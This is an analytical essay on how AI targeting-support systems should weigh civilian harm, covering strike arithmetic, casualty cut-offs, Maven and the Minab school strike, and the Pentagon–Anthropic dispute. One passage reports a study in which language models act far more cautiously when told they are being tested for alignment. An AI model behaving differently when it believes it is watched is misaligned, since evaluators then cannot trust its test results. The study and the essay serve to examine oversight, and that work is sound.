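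An army can seldom attack everything at once, so the order of the list matters. Suppose two ammunition depots have equal military value, but one is beside a block of flats and the other is in a desert. A system that ranks targets by military value alone scores them equally, while one that also subtracts expected civilian harm ranks the desert depot higher. Steven Feldstein, a former American diplomat interviewed in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), thinks armies now use these systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible. American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran and 13,000 within a month. The seemingly technical choice to rank for speed and volume also determines how much the presence of civilians near a target counts.

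The last place where the choice of standard matters is the officer's screen. Livingstone (2026) reports in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* that Maven uses Anthropic's Claude model to rank targets by strategic importance and draft a legal justification for each strike. An officer who reads only a justification sees one side of the case. If the software also drafted the best objection, the officer would be working to a stricter standard, even though the system's rules had not changed.

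Confidence scores can mislead in a similar way. According to Pentagon data from 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. Those figures may be out of date. More worryingly, an experimental Air Force system from 2021 was right about 25% of the time while its confidence score was 90%, so the score would have misled an officer who trusted it.

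### One village, two strikes

Sagan and Valentino's survey about Afghanistan supplies a simple case for comparing the three standards. Taliban leaders are meeting in a village. A small strike has a 45% chance of killing them and would kill 20 villagers, while a large one has a 90% chance and would kill 200. The large strike therefore costs 180 more lives and adds 0.45 to the chance of success:

180 ÷ 0.45 = 400 extra deaths per additional expected success.

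If an army faced this choice many times and always took the large strike over the alternative, it would kill 400 more villagers for each extra meeting it destroyed. The large strike's average is only about 222 deaths per success (200 ÷ 0.9), so a screen that displayed the average would make the large strike look much less deadly, compared with the alternative, than it is.

Under a legal standard, the system first checks whether the target is lawful. Both strikes pass the rule of distinction because the target is lawful and the villagers' deaths are collateral. To test proportionality, the system then needs a value for the target. Let V be the most civilian deaths that guaranteed success would justify, and suppose that a 45% chance of success counts as 45% of the advantage. The small strike passes if 20 ≤ 0.45 × V, so V must be at least about 44. The large one passes if 200 ≤ 0.9 × V, so V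 must be at least about 222.

Nobody can say what V is, so the values of V used here are invented. If the leaders are unimportant and V is 10, both strikes are excessive and the system should recommend neither. If V is 300, both are proportionate, and the recommendation depends on the ranking rule. A system that discards excessive strikes and then ranks the rest by chance of success picks the large one. A system that subtracts expected deaths from expected value scores the small strike at 0.45 × 300 − 20 = 115 and the large one at 0.9 × 300 − 200 = 70, so it picks the small one. It would pick the large strike only if V were above 400.

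For any V between 222 and 400, the large strike is proportionate when judged alone, yet its extra deaths outweigh its extra chance of success. The duty of precautions may not settle the choice. It requires attackers to minimise harm, which favours the small strike, but an officer could argue that a plan with half the chance of success is not a real alternative. Two developers could therefore both claim to have implemented the law, even if one's system chose the small strike and the other's chose the large one, which would kill 180 more people.

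A tighter professional limit does not use V. If an army lets its officers approve strikes expected to kill up to 25 civilians, the system can offer the small strike to the officer on duty but has to send the large one to a higher commander. If the army forbids strikes on occupied houses unless its own troops are in danger, the system cannot recommend either strike, but it might suggest following the leaders and attacking them on the road. The limit is easy to check, but it is crude because it treats a minor commander and the head of the Taliban alike unless somebody adds a second figure.

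A model fitted to the survey answers would instead recommend the small strike against low-ranking leaders and the large one against senior leaders. Only 44% of respondents preferred the large strike when the leaders were low-ranking, but a majority must have preferred it when they were senior. The model would never recommend leaving the village alone, because the survey did not offer that option.

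By the arithmetic above, a person should prefer the large strike only if killing the leaders is worth more than 400 villagers' lives. The 44% of Americans who preferred it probably don't think this about men who hardly matter to the war. More likely, they compared a 90% chance of success with a 45% chance and chose the plan that would probably work. A model cannot distinguish these explanations from their answers alone, so it would assign a very high value to killing low-ranking Taliban and use that value when assessing a strike on the next village.

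### When the attack aims at the villagers

In the chemical weapons version of the survey, the large strike would kill 500 villagers, which works out to 480 ÷ 0.45, or about 1,067 extra deaths per additional success. Most respondents still preferred the large strike even when American forces would deliberately target the villagers' homes.

A simple model of these choices gives each option a score:

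score = a × chance of success − b × civilian deaths − c × (1 if the deaths are deliberate, 0 if not).

Fitting the model means finding the weights a, b and c that best reproduce what people chose. Respondents were no less likely to choose the strike when the killing was deliberate, so the data give no reason to set c above zero. The model would therefore recommend the attack on the homes just as it recommended the attack on the plant. It would do so even without bugs or bad data, because it would have learned what these respondents chose.

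The model would also assign less value to villagers' lives when they supported the Taliban politically, because respondents were more willing to accept the large strike in that case. Removing political support as a feature might not help, because a system with enough data could infer it from the region or from whose sermons people listen to. Adding the answers about Esor would give the model a penalty for civilian targets but, as with Mashhad, a large enough gain would outweigh it.

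The professional limit does no better if it counts only deaths. A limit of 25 would allow an attack that killed 20 people, even if the attack targeted a family's home to frighten the neighbours. A fixed prohibition would rule out that attack, provided the system represents an attack's purpose as well as its effects.

The survey also hid an option that a competent planner would notice. If one small strike on the plant fails, the army can try again. Suppose each attempt has an independent 45% chance of success and would kill another 20 villagers. The chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds is

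1 − 0.55⁴ ≈ 0.91,

which is slightly better than the large strike, at a cost of no more than 80 lives instead of 500. These assumptions may fail, since the Taliban could move the chemicals after the first attack, and leaders at a meeting would certainly scatter. But a plant is harder to move than a meeting. A system that only ranks the options people give it would miss this plan, whichever standard it followed.

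### Forty villagers for one soldier

Respondents split almost evenly between artillery that would kill 200 Afghan villagers and a house-to-house assault that would kill 5 American soldiers. If an even split means the two losses weigh the same, then 40 villagers (200 ÷ 5) count as much as one soldier. A developer who needed such a ratio could use this one and say it came from the American public.

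It would be a mistake to treat 40 villagers per soldier as a rate that most people hold. If everyone held it, almost everyone would choose the artillery when 50 soldiers were at risk, because those soldiers would be worth 2,000 villagers. Nearly three-quarters did, and the rest chose the assault. Taken at face value, the two results suggest that about half the public sets the rate above 40, a quarter sets it somewhere between 4 and 40, and a quarter sets it below 4 or refuses the trade. About half the public is therefore on each side of 40, but few people may hold that rate themselves.

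Other surveys give different rates. The answers about Esor imply about 150 foreign civilians per American. In the 2024 version of the Iran story, support for a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians reached 50% only when 40,000 soldiers were at risk, which implies a rate of 2.5. The stories differ in the weapon, the enemy and the size of the numbers, so the rates are unlikely to match exactly. But designers could cite a survey of Americans to support either rate, and a system set at 150 would accept sixty times as many civilian deaths per soldier saved as one set at 2.5.

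The artillery and the assault also differ in ways the ratio doesn't reflect. Some respondents may have doubted that an assault would spare every villager, or expected it to go wrong and kill more than 5 soldiers. The model would treat those doubts about the scenario as a judgement about what Afghan lives are worth.

### Cut-off values

A cut-off value is the number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needs approval from a higher authority. Armies used cut-offs long before they had AI, and they are easy to program into software. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American air commanders needed approval from Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, for any strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. Michael Gordon reported in The New York Times that July that commanders had proposed more than 50 such strikes and that all of them won approval. The cut-off may still have discouraged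 staff from proposing others.

American limits on civilian casualties later varied with the target. Peter Gersten, a retired general who helped run the air campaign against Islamic State, said in 2021 that the limit for Osama bin Laden would have been 30, while for a low-level commander it was typically zero. This is a rough form of proportionality, since the limit rises with the target's importance.

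Journalists have reported much looser limits for ordinary fighters in Gaza. In April 2024, Yuval Abraham of +972 Magazine, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, described a program called Lavender that rated residents of Gaza by how likely they were to be militants. At one point it had marked as many as 37,000 people. The officers told him that early in the war the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant Lavender marked, and on several occasions more than 100 for a senior commander. They also said a check had found the program right about 90% of the time, and they often spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving the bombing. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants, described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence, and said it assessed each strike individually.

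In December 2024, The New York Times reported from its own investigation that an order issued on October 7, 2023, the day of Hamas's attack on Israel, let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike. In earlier wars in Gaza, the limit had often been zero and had seldom reached 10. The Israeli military acknowledged that its rules had changed but said it had followed the law.

The American limit of 30 and the Israeli limit of 20 are similar, but who may approve a strike below the limit, how valuable the target must be, and how many strikes there are matter more. A limit of 20 for a single raid on a senior commander permits at most 20 expected civilian deaths. Applied to separate strikes on 1,000 junior militants, the same limit permits up to 20,000 without senior review. If software supplies names faster than analysts could, an unchanged limit can therefore permit far more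 deaths.

Staying under a limit does not make a strike lawful. But an officer with a queue of targets may read "below the cut-off" as "approved", and a system that rewards approved strikes would encourage that reading. The system might also learn to produce estimates just under the limit, or to split one attack with 30 expected deaths into two with 15 each. An army could look for this by checking whether its estimates cluster at 19 or 29.

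A cut-off limits the estimated number of deaths, which may be far from the true number. The New York Times reported that Israeli officers often estimated how many people were in a building from phone use across the wider neighbourhood. If several families were sheltering in one house, this method could miss them, and the strike would still appear to be within the limit.

### What language models do when nobody sets the standard

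A targeting adviser built on a general-purpose language model starts with preferences that nobody in the army chose. In Drinkall's 90 simulated crises, three now-superseded models broke the rule of distinction at rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. He also gave the models' attacks a simulated casualty value, modelled on the American cut-off. The average rose from 16.5 in the early turns of a crisis to 27.7 in the late ones. Under a limit of 20, the typical late attack would have needed approval, while the typical early one would not. A test that asked each model a single question at the start would have missed this rise.

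Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, tested newer systems on a different decision, whether to start a war. He told 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, that they led a country and wanted to force another government to change its policy. The probability of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost could each be low or high, which made 32 combinations. Each model rated every combination ten times, from 0 (definitely do not start the war) to 100.

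The models were generally reluctant, with an average willingness of 20.7. The probability of success had the largest effect for 17 of the 20 models, and civilian victims had the largest for the other three. Chupilkin found that a high chance of success raised willingness by 1.14 standard deviations, while high civilian casualties lowered it by 0.81. High domestic support raised it by 0.60, nearly twice the effect of heavy military losses. A political leader has good reasons to care about public support, but if this tendency carried over to targeting, a model would give weight to public opinion even after its developer had chosen the law as the standard.

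Chupilkin then repeated the experiment with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" added at the beginning. Average willingness fell to 7.3, and all 20 models became more reluctant. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview fell from 26.8 to 0.06. Civilian victims now had the largest effect for 12 models, and success did for the other eight.

With the sentence, civilian victims moved to the top of the models' ranking mostly because the weights on other considerations fell. On the common scale, the weights on success, domestic support, military victims and economic cost all dropped. The weight on civilian victims hardly changed, and the small increase could be chance.

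Chupilkin notes that these results do not show that any model was deceiving anyone. They also concern a bare choice about war, with "high" and "low" in place of numbers, so a developer can't use them to estimate how many deaths a model would accept to destroy a depot. But they do weaken any certificate based on an announced test. An army might measure a model's respect for the law of war when the model is told it is being tested, then deploy it among officers who never mention a test. A better test would present the same strikes with and without the announcement, and compare the weight the model gives each factor as well as its final answers.

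The sentence makes the models more cautious, but that doesn't justify leaving it in permanently. A model that answers almost zero to everything can't help users tell a bad strike from a defensible one, and nobody has shown that the effect would last through months of use.

A newer group of tests checks models against doctrine. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and Zhang, 2026) tests 21 commercial models with 519 questions based on the law of war, the rules of engagement and the Pentagon's ethics regulation, and reports critical gaps. *WARBENCH* (2026) uses extreme scenarios to look for models' blind spots about international law. These tests suit rules with agreed answers, such as the ban on attacking civilians, better than they suit proportionality. A model can also answer a legal question correctly and still choose differently while running a campaign, so high scores on doctrine would not replace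 a simulation like Drinkall's.

### Maven in Somalia

Simulations show what a model might recommend, but they can't test the argument for these systems, which is that they make real attacks more precise. Airwars, which counts civilian casualties, has looked for signs of this in Somalia, where Maven's image-recognition software arrived in December 2017. Its analysis, *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), found no evidence that the software reduced harm.

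Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) reports that Airwars recorded 64 alleged American strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths in the two years before Maven arrived, and 153 strikes and at least 79 deaths in the two years after. The share of strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians rose from about one in seven to more than one in five.

Most of the extra deaths came from the greater number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 25 deaths per 64 strikes, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. So roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths came from the increase in strikes, and the other 19 or so came from more deaths per strike.

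Neither part can be attributed to the software. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. His administration loosened the rule that strikes there required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed, and it let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so Airwars cannot compare them with strikes that did not. According to the analysis, drawing significant conclusions about AI's role is close to impossible.

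The figures are still useful against the opposite claim, which Palantir made to Airwars, that its technology is critical to protecting civilians. If better detection protected civilians by itself, one would hope to see the share of harmful strikes fall, but it rose. The most likely explanation is that when an army uses a looser standard, a tool for finding more targets helps it carry out more strikes under that standard. The numbers fit this explanation but don't prove it.

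A 2019 attack in Syria shows how a correct detection can contribute to a wrong decision. American special forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the village of Barisha. Shabibi reports that Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack on it. A survivor named Barakat told NPR that he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press. The friends died, and he lost an arm. The American military rejected his claim of harm.

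If his account is right, the software correctly showed a vehicle but could not show who was inside. Because everyone expected the enemy that night, the marker on the screen may have seemed more informative than it was. A system built around the presumption of civilian status would have shown the vehicle as unidentified and left the commander to find a reason to attack it.

### The school in Minab

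On the first day of the war with Iran, an American missile killed more than 150 people at an elementary school in Minab. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had once been inside the base's perimeter, but a fence went up between them between 2013 and 2016. The New York Times (2026) found from satellite images that the watchtowers were gone, the school had its own public entrances and a sports field, and its walls had been painted blue and pink. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which helps the Pentagon develop targets, still had the building coded as military when it passed the target to Central Command.

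The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, so most of what is known comes from officials who spoke to reporters. *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, relays American press accounts that an intelligence analyst had noticed the changes as early as 2019, but that the analyst's note went into a system not connected to the main targeting database. *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026) cites a CNN investigation in which three sources said that the targeting platform warned users to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored the warnings for "expediency".

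The role of AI is disputed. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the site. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* quotes former officials who blame people, because a fixed base like this one would have been on a list Central Command had kept for decades. Both could be true, because a program that works from an old list will recommend the sites on it. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) reports that the unreleased review identified outdated intelligence, reliance on Maven, and the reduction in civilian-harm staff as causes.

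None of the three standards could have prevented the strike on the school once the software treated its record of the building as true. A legal filter would have classified the building as military and allowed the strike. A cut-off value would have been applied to an estimate that may not have included any pupils. A model fitted to public opinion would have treated the school as an enemy base, with no American soldiers at risk. Proportionality could not have helped either. As the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* points out, the school was the direct object of the strike, so the children were not collateral deaths in an attack on the base.

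Even a very good database would not remove the problem at this speed. The real share of correct records is unknown, but at a hypothetical 99%, about ten of the first day's 1,000 targets would still have been based on wrong records. The same error rate over 13,000 targets would produce 130 mistakes.

A standard can still determine how doubtful facts are handled, and the three candidates differ on this. Surveys give no guidance, because respondents are told what the target is and how many people will die. Professional practice includes red teams that argue against a target, but only while an army funds them. The law is the most demanding, since it requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of outdated intelligence in Minab shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. That argument is persuasive because the building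 had stood in the same place for years and a recent photograph would have shown a playground.

A developer could build this duty into software by making records expire. After a set period without fresh confirmation, the system would treat a building as unverified and refuse to recommend it. The platform used before Minab apparently had warnings that people clicked past. A block would have been harder to ignore, but an army might lose the chance to hit a mobile launcher while it waited for a new image. For fixed buildings, the delay would usually do little harm, so the rule could be strict for them and looser for targets that move.

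The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes a proposal to check targets automatically against public services such as Google Maps and flag anything odd for a person to review. The school had a website and was active on social media, so such a check would have had a good chance of finding it.

Some Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir, which supplies Maven, says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in it. The staff may therefore have taken the absence of a warning to mean that somebody had checked the intelligence. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that armies rarely ask for features that prevent such harm and so don't get them. An army that wants this check has to ask for it and decide in advance that any target that fails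 will be taken off the list.

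## Who decides when the standards conflict

Before the Minab strike, apparently nobody had settled whether Central Command or Palantir would check for outdated intelligence. The same confusion can arise over the standard itself, because it involves three powers. One is choosing the standard, such as a limit of 25 expected civilian deaths. Another is interpreting it, for instance by deciding whether the depot's night watchmen count towards the 25. The third is judging afterwards whether the army kept to it. An office that held all three could raise the limit, leave out the deaths it preferred not to count, and then clear itself of any violation.

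### Who holds the powers today

States make the law of war together, through treaties and customary practice, so no government can loosen it alone, but each can set stricter rules for its own forces. In the United States, Congress has the constitutional power to make rules for the armed forces, but it leaves most of the detail to the Pentagon, which writes policy, and to commanders, who issue rules of engagement. The supplier's engineers decide by default whatever Congress, the Pentagon and commanders leave open in a targeting-support system.

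The commander interprets the rules in the hours before a strike. Article 82 of Additional Protocol I requires states to make legal advisers available to commanders, but they can only advise. On larger questions, such as whether an armed conflict exists, a government's senior lawyers write opinions that military lawyers follow.

Armies mostly judge themselves, through their own investigations and courts martial. National courts differ in how far they will intervene. Israel's Supreme Court, in its 2006 judgment on targeted killing, required an independent investigation after such an attack. American judges usually don't intervene. In 1998 American missiles destroyed a medicine factory in Sudan that the U.S. government linked to chemical weapons. The owners denied the link and sued, but in 2010 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled that judges could not review the decision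 to attack.

The International Criminal Court can try individuals only when national authorities do not genuinely do so, and neither the United States nor Israel has joined it. Its statute also makes a disproportionate attack a crime only if the civilian harm was "clearly" excessive. A system designed only to protect officers from prosecution in that court would recommend some attacks that the Protocol forbids.

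### Reviews before a system enters service

Under Article 36 of the Protocol, a state that develops, buys or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must also determine, before using it, whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States is not bound by Article 36, but the Pentagon has required legal reviews of its weapons since the 1970s.

A targeting-support system should count as a "means or method" of warfare under Article 36, even if a ministry calls it office software because it fires nothing. A program that helps determine which buildings an army attacks changes how the army fights. Deciding when to repeat a review is harder. A new model is an obvious occasion, but a useful review also has to cover the settings, because an officer who raises a cut-off value from 5 to 20 without changing the model may endanger far more people than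 a new model would. Article 36 leaves each state to review its own weapons and does not require it to publish the results.

The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, which sets American policy on autonomy in weapons, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The directive does not require a person to approve every attack. It covers weapon systems, so software that only recommends targets can fall largely outside it.

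### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes Claude, fought publicly over who chooses the standard. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every AI services contract.

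According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Hegseth told Anthropic's executives on February 24 that their concerns were "understandable" but gave them three days to accept all lawful uses. If they refused, he would label the company a supply chain risk and shut it out of defence work, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats seem inconsistent, since the first implies that Claude is too dangerous to buy and the second that it is too important to do without.

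Anthropic refused, though its chief executive, Amodei (2026), agreed in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions. He said that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that today's models were not reliable enough to run them. He objected to mass domestic surveillance on principle because he thought it incompatible with democratic values, and he thought some forms of it were legal only because the law had not caught up with AI.

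On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the supply chain label. Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, gave the reasons a few days later in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, had questioned the use of Claude in one, and wanted an "approval role in the operational decision chain". Michael later explained the last charge by saying that Anthropic had offered at a December 2025 meeting to allow exceptions to its limits, but that the Pentagon would have had to call the company in real time to ask for one.

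Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two statutes, and the courts disagreed. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on August 27 that the government had illegally punished the company for criticising it. She found no evidence that Anthropic could see, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The company had no technical means of enforcing its written limits. She also found that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, which Anthropic had never disputed.

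The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite conclusion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* on September 25, 2026, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk. Restrictions built into the model had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users, and a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure that the model would work when needed. Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

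The wording of the statutes explains part of the difference. The statute in the California case covers sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", while the one in the Washington case covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product. The judges also interpreted the same events differently. Katsas saw a supplier that had refused an essential contract term, while Lin saw retaliation. Lin noted that the dispute over the operation consisted of one unnamed executive's comment to a contractor, and that Amodei then assured the Pentagon he had no objection. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the D.C. Circuit relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat.

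The Pentagon can keep removing Claude under the statute that the D.C. Circuit upheld. As of September, it was due to move all its classified AI work to other suppliers by October, according to Vincent (2026) in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because in three major cases since 2018 the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

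Neither of Anthropic's limits covered how many civilians a strike may kill. Under its terms, officers could use Claude to rank bombing targets, as they reportedly did in Iran, with any cut-off for civilian deaths they chose, provided the attacks were not autonomous.

### What a supplier may refuse

Hegseth said that "unelected tech executives" must not determine the fate of the armed forces. This is a serious argument, because voters can remove a president but not a chief executive, and an officer planning an operation has to know that his tools will work. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, Thayer (2026) accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but he objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of something the army depends on. If Michael's account of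 the December meeting is right, the real-time call is a good example, because an army under attack should not have to phone a company for permission to defend itself.

The best argument for Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons is that a manufacturer knows how its product fails. Amodei told the Pentagon that the limits came from knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". A crane maker can likewise state a maximum load without claiming a veto over construction. But by this reasoning, the limit should lapse once the models become reliable enough. The limit on surveillance needs a different defence, since Amodei's complaint there was about the law. Congress is the proper body to fix a bad law, but a company doesn't have to supply its product for a practice it thinks wrong while Congress decides.

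A supplier therefore seems entitled to rule out a whole category of use, if it does so openly and before signing a contract. The government can then buy elsewhere. Approving uses case by case is much harder to justify, because it gives the power to interpret to people who have neither the intelligence reports nor public office. Undisclosed limits trained into a model are worse still, since an officer may discover them only when the model refuses. If only one company could supply what an army needed, even an open refusal would come close to a veto. That was not the case here by Hegseth's own account, since he told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns.

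Former service secretaries and retired senior officers were among those who filed briefs for Anthropic in its case against the Pentagon, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

OpenAI signed a deal with the Pentagon within a day of the ban on Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists the company's red lines, including a ban on using its technology to direct autonomous weapons. But the contract permits "all lawful purposes" and bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Since Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve every attack, that clause may forbid very little.

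OpenAI says the contract refers to the laws and policies in force when it was signed, so later changes would not loosen it. Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, conclude from the published wording and Supreme Court precedent that this appears to be wrong. The wording supports them, because it gives a date for the directive in a sentence about testing but no date where it mentions human control. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, suggested on a Lawfare podcast that OpenAI might be relying on the Pentagon's guidelines in good faith while the Pentagon reasoned that it could change them.

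OpenAI's stronger protection is technical. It supplies its models only through the cloud, runs and can update its own safety software, and keeps cleared staff involved. The Pentagon expelled one supplier because it feared the company might interfere with its model, but signed with another that kept far more practical control. This makes it hard to believe that the technology was the main issue.

Companies can drop the limits they set for themselves. After its employees protested its work on Maven in 2018, Google let the contract lapse and pledged not to build AI for weapons. It dropped the pledge in February 2025.

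### When the public wants what the law forbids

No vote can make the bombing of Mashhad lawful. A legislature could repeal its own war-crimes statutes, but the bombing would still break international law, and other states could prosecute the officers responsible. The public can still lawfully press its government to negotiate, send more troops or end the war.

A targeting-support system should decline to plan such an attack, say why, and offer to help with lawful alternatives. It should also record the request and send the record to a legal office or an inspector outside the chain of command. It should not refer the request upward in this case, because the order may have come from the top and nobody there has the authority to approve it.

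### When the law permits what the profession rejects

The commander who would not bomb the depot next to a family of six was following a stricter standard than the law requires. His superiors can overrule him, a minister can overrule them, and a legislature can overrule the minister. Officers can argue and, as a last resort, resign, but if they could block lawful orders as a profession, they would be governing the country on those matters.

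If a lawful strike breaks the army's own policy, the system should warn the officer rather than refuse, send the decision to whoever may grant an exception, and record that person's name and reasons. If the minister later loosens the policy, the system should follow the new version only after someone has signed for the change. Officers also need protection when they reject the system's recommendations, because cautious commanders will learn to stop doing so if it logs every rejection as a missed target.

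### When a government's own reading is the problem

Since September 2025, American forces have attacked boats in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific that the government says carry drugs. The administration told Congress that the United States was in an armed conflict with drug cartels, which would allow soldiers to kill suspected smugglers as if they were enemy fighters. Most independent specialists reject that claim, and the United Nations human rights chief, Volker Türk, said the strikes violated human rights law. If they are right, the law of war provides no legal basis for killing these people, however accurately software identifies the boats.

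Under an "any lawful use" clause, the government's lawyers in practice decide what is lawful until somebody with authority disagrees, as courts sometimes do. In 2002 President George W. Bush decided that a basic guarantee of humane treatment in the Geneva Conventions did not cover al-Qaeda prisoners. The Supreme Court ruled in *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* that it did. The ruling came four years after Bush's decision, even though the man who brought the case was alive and had lawyers. People killed at sea cannot sue, and the ruling on the Sudanese factory suggests that their families would struggle to get a hearing. A legislature or the next government can also reject a government's reading of the law, but soldiers and suppliers can only withdraw their own help.

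Developers shouldn't program software to take sides in disputes among legal scholars, because they would then be taking over the power to interpret the law. But the software can check whether each strike would still be lawful if the disputed reading were wrong. An attack on an enemy warship in an undisputed war would be lawful either way, while an attack on a smuggler's boat would be lawful only under the disputed reading. When a strike depends on that reading, the system should show this on the screen, name the official who adopted the reading, refer the case to a lawyer outside the chain of command, and keep a record that a court could later review.

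The system should reject some interpretations of the law outright. For example, if a memo declared every adult in Mashhad a fighter, the system should treat bombing the city as an attack on civilians and decline to take part.

### Orders that nobody may obey

In October 1956 Israeli border policemen shot dead nearly fifty Arab villagers at Kafr Qasim who were coming home from work and did not know a curfew had begun. The policemen said they had followed orders, but a court convicted eight of them. Judge Benjamin Halevy wrote that a manifestly unlawful order has a "black flag" flying above it. Customary law now requires every combatant to disobey such an order. In less obvious cases, a soldier may generally presume that an order is lawful unless he knows otherwise.

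Software can copy part of this arrangement. A fixed ban on attacking civilians serves as the black flag, and warnings cover the doubtful orders. But the soldiers' duty also works because a minister who wants a massacre needs hundreds of people to carry it out, and any of them may refuse. If a program replaces them, he needs only the person who controls its settings. A refusal built into software works as a check only if the people it restrains can't remove it, so changing the ban should require the consent of someone outside the command, such as an independent legal office.

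The system will sometimes refuse in error. It may mistake an ammunition store for a clinic, or the enemy may have painted a red cross on the roof. An officer should be able to correct the facts and sign the correction, but should not be able to waive the rule without disputing the facts.

The division of labour can also hide the unlawfulness of an attack from the people who carry it out. The policemen at Kafr Qasim could see the villagers in front of them. In Minab, as far as anyone has reported, nobody received an order to bomb a school, so nobody saw a manifestly unlawful order to refuse. The duty to refuse can't protect civilians unless the software shows people the facts that would make them refuse, such as the age of a record or a playground in a recent photograph. That duty still belongs to people, and following a system's recommendation is no better a defence than following a captain's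 order.

### Law as the floor

These answers suggest a layered scheme. The law of war sets the minimum standard, and nobody in the state that owns the system may configure the system to follow a lower one. The ministry and its commanders may set stricter policy, with a named person responsible for each change. The public acts through legislation, which can tighten the policy or demand audits but can't lower the minimum.

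For a strike on the depot, the system first checks that the target is military, that someone has verified it recently, and that no safer time or method would work. The plan to bomb Mashhad would fail these checks. If the depot strike passes, the system applies the army's own limit on expected deaths and sends the case to a senior commander if the strike would exceed it. A statute might require the ministry to report approvals above the limit to the legislature.

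A law can stay in force when public opinion changes. In 2015 Congress restricted American interrogators to the methods in the Army's field manual, which excludes waterboarding. Trump campaigned for waterboarding the next year, and Gift's experiments suggest that he shifted conservative opinion towards it, but the statute remained in force.

The obvious objection to this scheme is that the law sets a clear minimum on only some questions. The ban on attacking civilians is firm enough to program, but experts disagree too much about proportionality to program that. For ordinary air strikes, most of the protection would therefore have to come from policy, which a minister can change. Governments could reduce the problem by publishing an outer limit for each class of target. But a published limit might become a quota, and the official's choice of limit would matter more in practice than the treaty.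 The objection is largely right, because the scheme establishes who must answer for the limit but not what the limit should be.

Another objection is that the government interprets the floor while fighting the war. It has a strong incentive to find its own attacks lawful, and if it has also dismissed its independent lawyers, as Hegseth did, there may be nobody inside to contradict it. Courts and inspectors help where they have access and jurisdiction, and allies can refuse to share intelligence for strikes they think illegal, but the enemy's civilians still have no neutral judge during the war. The law of war has the same weakness without any software, so this doesn't count against layers in particular. It does mean that when a government says its system complies with the law, the claim comes from a party to the war.

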